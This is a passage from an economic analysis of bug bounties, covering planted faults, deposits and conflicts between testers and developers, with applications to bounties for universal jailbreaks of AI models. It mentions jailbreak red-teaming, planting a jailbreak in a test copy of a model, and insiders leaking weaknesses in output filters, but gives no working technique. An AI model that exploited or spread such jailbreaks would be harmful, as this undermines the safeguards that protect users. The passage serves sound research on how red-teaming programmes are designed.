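One of Li's remedies is to stage attacks so that challengers always have something to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) develop the same idea for bounties in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*. The developer plants a fault, offers a reward for it, and hopes that people looking for it will find real ones too.

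The main result is that one planted fault is enough. A planted fault serves only to attract testers, and the easiest one to find does this best, so the developer gains nothing by spreading the money over several. In one example, two testers each decide whether to search for a real fault that has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The developer values the fault at 2 and can promise rewards of at most 0.5. Without a planted fault, each tester searches with a probability of 12%. When the developer moves about 40% of the promised money to a planted fault that anyone who looks will find, that probability rises to 22% and the developer's expected gain rises by 26%.

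Gersbach and colleagues expect planted faults to help most when the developer values real faults highly, when its budget is small, or when real faults are likely to exist. Planted faults can still help with very safe systems, but the developer gains less. In the example, it gains about 75 times less if the real fault has only a 5% chance of existing. The gain shrinks because the developer in the model values only faults that testers find. The model leaves out the value of an honest search that finds nothing, which should also matter to a developer that wants evidence of safety.

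The model also treats a search as a single effort that can find every fault at once. A real tester might stop searching after collecting the reward for the easy planted fault.

Testers need to know that the planted fault exists. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered code at the start and reveal the code at the end. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof would show from the start that the fault exists without revealing where it is, but Gersbach and colleagues warn that such proofs are still difficult for practical software. With an AI system, the developer would also have to plant the weakness in a test copy and choose a harmless topic, because anyone who found a jailbreak planted in a public model could use it.

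Planted faults work well with deposits. A developer could first read reports from testers who had found a planted fault, as Gersbach and colleagues suggest, or waive the deposit for those testers. They would have shown some skill without paying anything or giving their names. The developer would need to change the fault regularly, because someone would eventually post the answer online.

### What an unclaimed reward proves

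In Schechter's view, an unclaimed $1,000 reward suggests that a product costs at least $1,000 to break. This is only convincing if enough capable people looked. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a universal jailbreak, and that its testers would find and report one 90% of the time. If nobody claims the reward, the chance that one exists falls to 9%. If a deposit drives away half of those testers, and all of them are equally good, the rest would find a jailbreak only 68% of the time. An unclaimed reward would then leave a 24% chance that one exists.

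Testers also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In the programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, the number of finds per week fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. After a year, it would be about a fifth of the number in the first week. Some of the decline came from a shortage of easy faults, but existing programmes also received fewer reports in months when new programmes opened.

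Planted faults can help measure how hard people looked, but only if they are about as difficult to find as the real ones. If testers find only three of ten planted faults and no real ones, that is weak evidence that no real ones exist. In the example, it would lower the chance of a jailbreak only from 50% to 41%. A single easy fault would attract testers best, but finding it would show only that somebody had looked. Any developer that cites an unclaimed reward as proof of safety should at least publish the size of the deposit, the number of people who searched and what they found.

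### Ways to exclude fewer people

The simplest concession is a free first report. Most of these reports would be wrong, since the vast majority of new testers at Google never find a confirmed fault. They may still be worth reading, because with the costs in the earlier worked example, triage pays for itself if at least 2% of reports are valid. Spammers could open a new account for every report, so a free first report needs a limit. Immunefi has one that might work. According to Oyama and colleagues, it allows new testers at most one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward.

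After that, reputation could replace cash, as Stenberg's readers proposed, though testers would have to pay deposits again after several false reports. The developer could also let testers leave part of their first reward in their account to cover later deposits, so they never have to send money in.

Waivers for people who can't afford the deposit are harder to run, because asking testers to prove they are poor would be intrusive and slow. A sponsor, such as a university or charity, could pay the deposit instead. If it backed 100 reports at $100 each and 60 were valid, it would lose $4,000, or about $67 for every real fault. It would also have a reason to check each report before sending it, which would save the developer some triage. But sponsors would probably favour people they already know.

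None of this would do much to help a user who comes across one bad answer and doesn't want a reward. That user needs a free way to report it that offers no payment, and the curl project still receives valid reports on those terms.

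## Where do testers' interests part from developers' interests?

A user who reports a bad answer for free usually just wants the developer to fix it. A tester who works for rewards wants to earn as much as possible per hour, while the developer wants a safer system at a reasonable price. Either side can disappoint the other without breaking the rules, and both can sometimes gain by cheating.

Ozment described how each side might cheat in Schechter's market for software faults, but only in theory. The best source on testers' actual experiences is *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, for which Akgul and colleagues in 2019 began questioning people who hunt for software faults. In one survey, 56 hunters listed what mattered to them. In another, 159 rated the importance of 54 factors, and 24 hunters also gave interviews. Each interview mainly covered the factors that person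 cared about most, so the number of interviewees with a complaint doesn't show how common that complaint is.

### Cheap faults and dangerous ones

Testers have a reason to look for the faults that earn them the most for their time, even if other faults are more dangerous. Suppose a minor fault pays $250, and a report of one takes two hours and has an 80% chance of earning the reward. The tester makes $100 an hour on average. If a dangerous fault pays $20,000, but a search for one takes 40 hours and succeeds one time in 20, the average is $25 an hour. The developer would have to offer $80,000 for the dangerous fault to match the hourly return on the minor one.

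*Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos' account of its own software bounty, says that some hunters go for large numbers of easy faults, which skews the results towards minor ones. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that is good at finding software faults.) In 2025 Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a single fault but paid $59,400 in total for about 52 reports, or roughly $1,100 each. The average may also be low because Sophos' firewall has become harder to break into.

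Three of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed chose bounties mainly by their rewards for low- and medium-severity faults, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Another looked for programmes that paid nothing, because faults there were easier to find.

A flat deposit narrows this conflict slightly. If testers lose $100 on each invalid report, they earn $90 an hour instead of $100 from the minor faults in the example, and still earn $25 an hour from the dangerous ones if the developer accepts every report of those. But a large deposit could widen the conflict by steering testers away from dangerous behaviour that is hard to prove.

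### One fault, several reports

A tester who finds one fault can try to earn several rewards by describing it in several reports. With a $500 reward, five accepted reports of the same fault earn $2,500. A refundable deposit doesn't reduce that sum, because the tester gets all five deposits back. A $100 burn on each report reduces it to $2,000, but an honest tester who sends one report then earns $400 instead of $500.

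AI tools could make it easier to split one flaw into several reports. Sophos quotes Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd as saying that skilled hackers now find one way around a permission check and use AI to repeat it across many of a customer's sites. He doesn't accuse them of splitting reports, and separate reports might be fair if each site needs its own repair.

A developer can remove most of a tester's incentive to report one fault as several by paying once for everything that a single repair would fix. This is harder with a language model, because more training may block twelve of twenty wordings of a jailbreak and leave eight working. The developer could call those eight part of the old fault, while the tester could call them a new one. The developer is also tempted to merge two separate faults and pay only once.

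The bias bounty designed by Globus-Harris and colleagues avoids much of this argument if the developer pays in proportion to the improvement. A tester then earns no more for five small improvements than for one large improvement of the same total size.

### Exaggerating and downgrading severity

Testers gain by exaggerating a fault's severity, while developers gain by playing it down. Stenberg's experience at curl illustrates the exaggeration. On the developers' side, 16 of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they had disagreed with a developer's evaluation of a report, usually over whether it counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. In the larger survey, dissatisfaction with such responses ranked second among the challenges of bug hunting.

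Some of these disagreements don't involve cheating. Eight interviewees blamed misunderstandings, and one admitted to sometimes submitting faults without reading the whole scope. Five believed that companies might trick hunters to avoid paying them. One described developers who got all the information they needed, repaired the fault, lowered its severity rating and then stopped answering.

A deposit that depends on the claimed severity discourages testers from exaggerating, but it can make unfair downgrading more profitable for developers. Suppose a critical fault pays $5,000, a minor one pays $250, and a tester who exaggerates loses a $530 deposit. A developer that wrongly downgrades a critical fault to a minor one saves $4,750. If it also keeps the deposit, it gains $5,280, or 11% more.

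The developer could send forfeited deposits to a charity and let testers appeal to an independent judge. Platforms that host bounties already offer mediation, but they usually can't overrule the developer's verdict. Eight interviewees had negative views of mediation and five had positive ones. Four thought platforms favour the companies that pay them.

### Waiting for a higher reward

A tester who expects the reward to rise, as it does in Schechter's market, may hold a fault back. If the reward is b₁ now and will be b₂ later, and h is the chance that a rival reports the fault or the developer fixes it in the meantime, waiting pays when

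(1 − h)·b₂ > b₁

OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak doubled from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. A tester who expected the increase would have gained on average by waiting to report a jailbreak if the chance of losing the reward in the meantime (h) was below 50%. Nobody has shown that a tester did this. A $100 deposit would barely change the decision. Even if the tester would forfeit the deposit when a rival reported first, waiting would still be more profitable on average whenever h was below 49.9%.

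Testers could also agree to delay reporting faults. To prevent this, Ozment proposes keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone. But outsiders need to know how many people searched before they can treat an unclaimed reward as evidence of safety. A developer could solve this by publishing the number after the bounty closes.

### Selling a fault elsewhere

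A tester can also sell a fault to someone who wants to exploit it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* divides hackers into three groups by how much they could gain from an attack. Some would never attack because it isn't worth their effort, some would attack unless the bounty paid more, and some would attack whatever the bounty paid. Rewards can dissuade only the second group, but a developer has to offer the same reward to people who would have accepted less. This gives the developer a reason to set rewards too low to dissuade some of that group.

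*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* cites a case in which Uber paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it over a fault that could have exposed its data. The highest reward listed in Uber's public bounty was $10,000.

A deposit makes selling elsewhere slightly more attractive. If the developer wrongly rejects 20% of valid claims and keeps those deposits, a tester with a valid claim loses an average of $20 on a $100deposit, or $1,000 on a $5,000 deposit. A criminal buyer could outbid the developer with an offer lower by that amount than it would need if there were no deposit. Testers of AI systems may also want attention more than money, and they can post a jailbreak on social media without putting down a deposit.

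Ozment was more worried about testers who report a fault, collect the reward, and then sell the fault before the developer repairs it. He proposed withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the fault before then. This works only if the tester expects to lose more than the buyer pays. If half of a $20,000 reward is at stake and the developer has a 30% chance of noticing an attack, the expected loss is $3,000, so a buyer offering $4,000 could still tempt the tester.

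A tester could also exploit a fault before reporting it. In 2022 someone using a pseudonym reported a fault to Sophos and received $20,000. Sophos later found that attackers had exploited it before the report arrived. Sophos can't prove that the tester was connected to them, but considers it possible that someone used the fault and then collected the reward. A refundable deposit would have made no difference, because the fault was real.

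### Insiders

An engineer could plant a subtle fault and have a friend report it for the bounty, or tell the friend about a fault that colleagues had already found. Ozment points out that a competitor could bribe an engineer even without a bounty, but that a bounty makes the fraud easier and cheaper to arrange. At an AI company, an insider might leak a weakness in the filter that screens the model's answers.

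A refundable deposit doesn't deter an engineer from planting a fault and colluding with a tester to claim the reward. Deposits discourage people who are unsure of their claims, but the person who planted a fault knows it is there. Ozment suggests paying engineers partly for the quality of their work, penalising those who collude, and running sting operations in which security staff pose as corrupt testers. He doesn't think any of these would remove the risk completely.

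### Finding a fault and repairing it

Most bounties pay for finding a fault, so the tester has no financial reason to help with the repair, though some testers help anyway. In May 2020 the German security company Code White reported a serious fault in a Sophos firewall, and Sophos released a repair the next day. Eleven days later Code White pointed out a possible way around that repair, and Sophos released a second one that month.

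A developer could encourage testers to help with repairs by paying those who defeat one. Some of the bug hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues considered the chance of such second payments when estimating how much they would earn from a programme. But these payments also give testers a reason not to report a weakness they notice in a planned repair until the developer has released the repair.

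Deposits don't affect this conflict, because a tester with a valid claim gets the money back whether or not the repair works. The developer could instead hold back a tenth of the reward until the tester has tried the repaired system, with a deadline so that a slow repair doesn't delay the payment indefinitely.

### Scope, duplicates and slow replies

Developers save money and staff time by paying for only a narrow range of faults. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting faults and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that covered AI, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, while 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations.

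Scope was also the most important factor when hunters in the larger survey chose a programme. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. Two said they might not report a possible fault, to avoid an argument about scope. A deposit that testers lose on out-of-scope reports would give them another reason to keep quiet, while a refunded deposit would leave the conflict over scope unchanged.

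Developers reply that their budgets are limited. One reward at Sophos' $80,000 maximum would have cost more than all the rewards it paid in 2025. A wider scope also means more reports to triage. Since late 2017, Sophos has received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 faults, or about 19%. A small AI company might reasonably decide to handle one kind of fault well instead of accepting reports of every kind and leaving them unanswered.

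A developer can also avoid paying by claiming that it already knew about a fault. Testers have trouble checking this, which is one reason Schechter wanted a trusted third party. Four interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that seeing the original report reassured them that the company wasn't lying. When that report is too sensitive to share, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each report as it arrives and later show the matching report to an independent judge. Refunding deposits for duplicates doesn't affect this conflict, but burning them makes a false claim of duplication cost the tester more.

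Slow or missing replies were the biggest challenge in the larger survey. Some hunters complained about the wait for a first answer, and others about the wait for payment. The cause may be a shortage of staff, but a deposit makes the delay worse for the tester. Someone with $300 can have three claims with $100 deposits open at a time, which allows about 156 claims a year if verdicts take a week, but only 12 if they take three months. Returning the deposit automatically after 30 days would help, even if the verdict on the reward took longer.

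### Confidentiality

Secrecy gives a developer time to repair a fault, but it can also hide embarrassing findings. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that the drone maker DJI threatened a hacker with legal action in a dispute over a nondisclosure agreement. The hacker was trying to report a fault through DJI's bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements in their programmes for universal jailbreaks, though nobody has shown that either company has used one to hide a finding.

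When developers keep reports secret, testers lose both publicity and useful information. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees learned from published reports, and ten used them to judge what a developer was like to work with. A developer that publishes nothing may therefore have more trouble attracting skilled testers.

Developers reply that publishing faults helps attackers. Four interviewees said that bounty hunters, too, can copy a published attack and try it on other companies. The danger is greater for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, since one developer may have blocked it while the others haven't. Longpre and colleagues want more sharing of reports, but they acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired faults would attract attackers. Their system doesn't store reports centrally, and it lets testers decide who receives them.

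A fixed period of secrecy would meet much of the developers' objection to publication while still letting testers publish eventually. Nine of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow some form of public disclosure. A developer that rejects a report as harmless should have little reason to forbid its publication. Reports on biology are an exception, because a rejected jailbreak may still include dangerous instructions.

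Requiring deposits from testers does not stop developers from suppressing reports of faults, and it could make suppression easier if testers lost their deposits for publishing. A deposit from the developer would help only if the contract set a publication date and the developer lost the money for blocking publication after that date.

### Legal threats and suspended accounts

Testers may also fear that a company will sue them, report them to the police or close their accounts. Many bounties offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Sixteen interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that bounties without a safe harbour were risky, and six would not consider them. But legal threats ranked near the bottom of the challenges in the larger survey, perhaps because many hunters already avoid programmes that lack protection.

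*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the risk of testing algorithms without an invitation. Four researchers wanted to use fake profiles and automated data collection to find out whether employment and housing sites discriminated by race or gender. This could break the sites' terms of service, and the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on their behalf.

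An AI company can also stop a tester by suspending their account, since most testers reach a model through the company's own service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes a technical safe harbour alongside the legal one, which would protect legitimate testers from losing access. Companies already give some testers early access or free computing time, but the companies choose who receives it.

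*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar protection with conditions. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose faults responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Developers could offer this protection without a new law by promising in contracts not to retaliate and stating on their websites that testing is allowed.

Developers can reasonably worry that such promises will also protect attackers who claim to be testers. In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a broad safe harbour can leave a company worse off if it reduces the legal risk for these attackers. Amazon deals with this by requiring testers to create accounts and identify themselves in the traffic they send. An AI developer could do the same, though registration would exclude people who need to stay anonymous. Only three of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared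 allow anonymous reports.

A deposit can't replace legal protection, since a tester who fears a lawsuit is unlikely to feel safer after paying $100. For some faults, even the developer's promise not to sue isn't enough. If an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing the evidence may be a crime, and the developer can't waive criminal law.

### Not wanting to know before a launch

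Developers may prefer not to learn about faults just before a launch. A serious report forces them to choose between delaying the product and releasing it with a known fault. If the fault later harms someone, the report is also evidence that they knew about it.

Public bounties can create a similar problem after launch. In an example from Ozment, one company pays for four faults and repairs them, while its competitor has no bounty and advertises that nobody has found any faults in its product. Customers switch to the competitor, even though its product may be worse. Ozment also points out that companies rushing to be first to market may not want to keep testing until reports stop.

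These examples are hypothetical, and a lack of testing doesn't prove that a company is avoiding bad news. Piao and colleagues think that many AI companies lack a reporting channel because they are young and put growth before security. Some developers look for faults early. Sophos ran a private bounty on an early version of its firewall, and Anthropic's bounty of August 2024 covered safeguards it had not yet released.

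A developer could also open a bounty and then sabotage it. Ozment describes three ways to do this with an accomplice who reports faults the developer already knows:

- The accomplice claims all the money that the developer has committed, so the bounty ends early.
- The accomplice claims a reward that has grown large, which resets it to its starting value.
- The developer advertises a high starting reward to attract testers, and the accomplice claims it before they can.

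If only the first successful tester is paid, a single report from the developer's accomplice could end the contest. Requiring a deposit from testers wouldn't prevent this, because the accomplice's claim is valid and the deposit would be refunded. Holding the developer's money in escrow with a third party makes the fraud harder, since the accomplice has to identify themselves to the third party and the developer has to explain the returned money in its accounts. Ozment also expects damage to the developer's reputation to discourage these tricks, but that is a weak deterrent for a company with little reputation to lose.

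### Harm to people outside the scheme

Testers and developers can deal honestly with each other and still neglect faults that harm other people. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 reported incidents involving AI. The companies mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents concerned the safety of the systems' outputs.

Suppose a fault would cost its developer $5,000 and outsiders $500,000. Searching for it takes $1,000 worth of a tester's time and has a 5% chance of success, so the tester needs a reward of at least $20,000 to break even. A developer that considers only its own losses won't offer more than $5,000. So nobody searches, even though each search would prevent an average of $25,000 of harm to outsiders if the developer fixed the faults testers found.

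A deposit can't correct this, because the problem is that the reward is too small, not that claims are dishonest. It may make the problem slightly worse by adding to the tester's risk. Someone else could add $15,000 to the reward. If one search in 20 succeeds, this would cost an average of $750 per search.

Governments can help fund bounties, as the European Union has done for some open-source software since 2017. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* compares subsidies for rewards with fines for security breaches. A subsidy lets a company rely more on outsiders and search less itself, which helps society if the company's own staff are poor at finding faults but may hurt if they are good at it. Fines lead the company to offer higher rewards and search harder itself, so they suit companies with capable staff.

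The comparison assumes that a breach harms only the company. Even then, the company offers smaller rewards than would be best for society, because it doesn't count what testers gain or the full benefit of turning attackers into testers. Harm to outsiders would presumably widen this gap. Making developers pay for that harm would give them a reason to repair faults as well as find them, but someone has to prove who caused it, which is difficult when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly worse advice.

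An insurer that pays for harm caused by an AI system would save money when testers find faults early. It could fund rewards itself or charge less to developers that run a good bounty. But it would have little reason to pay for reports of harm it doesn't insure, such as biased advice for which nobody could claim compensation.

A foundation could pay for faults that cost neither the developer nor an insurer anything. It would have no financial reason to reject valid claims, but it might run out of money or change its priorities. The curl project's rewards came from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, which stopped taking new submissions in March 2026.

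Outside money for rewards also creates work for the developer. With a $5,000 reward and a $100 deposit, a tester who spends $2 on a report needs a 2% chance of being right to break even. If a foundation raises the reward to $20,000, the tester needs only about a 0.5% chance. The deposit would have to rise to about $406 to keep the break-even chance at 2%. Without that increase, either the foundation would have to pay for triage as well, or the developer would have to pay to review the extra guesses that the larger reward attracted.

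A reward also does not guarantee a repair. If the fault in the example would cost the developer only $5,000 but repairing it would cost $30,000, the developer has no financial reason to repair it. A sponsor would need to help pay for the repair, or insist on the right to warn the public.

### How deposits affect each conflict

The table assumes that testers deposit $100 with each report and get it back for valid reports, duplicates and honest reports that are out of scope. If they exaggerate a fault's severity, the developer keeps the deposit. In the last column, the developer also places the reward and a bond with an independent judge, who hears appeals and sends forfeited deposits to charity instead. The developer loses the bond if the judge overturns its verdict. "Narrower" and "wider" compare each conflict with the same conflict under an open bounty.

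| Conflict | Open bounty | Deposit from testers only | Deposits from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers prefer cheap faults to dangerous ones | Quick, small rewards often pay better | Slightly narrower | Slightly narrower |
| Testers split one fault into several reports | Every accepted report pays | No change | No change |
| Testers exaggerate severity | Trying costs nothing | Narrower | Narrower |
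| Testers wait for a higher reward | Pays if rivals are unlikely to find the fault | No change | No change |
| Testers sell faults elsewhere | Pays if a buyer offers more than the expected reward | Slightly wider | Narrower if the judge makes payment more certain |
| Insiders plant or leak faults | Valid reports earn rewards | No change | No change |
| Testers don't help with repairs | Payment is for finding the fault | No change | No change |
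| Developers set a narrow scope | Many harmful faults earn nothing | No change | No change |
| Developers downgrade severity | Saves part of the reward | Wider | Narrower |
| Developers call a new fault known | Saves the whole reward | No change | Narrower if the judge can see earlier reports |
| Developers pay slowly | Testers wait for rewards | Wider, since deposits are tied up too | Narrower if delay costs the developer its bond |
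| Developers bury findings | Confidentiality terms can prevent publication | No change | Narrower only if the contract sets a publication date |
| Developers avoid learning of faults before a launch | They can open the bounty afterwards | No change | Narrower only if they commit the money before launch |
| Faults harm outsiders | Rewards reflect the developer's losses | No change, or slightly wider | No change without outside funding or liability |
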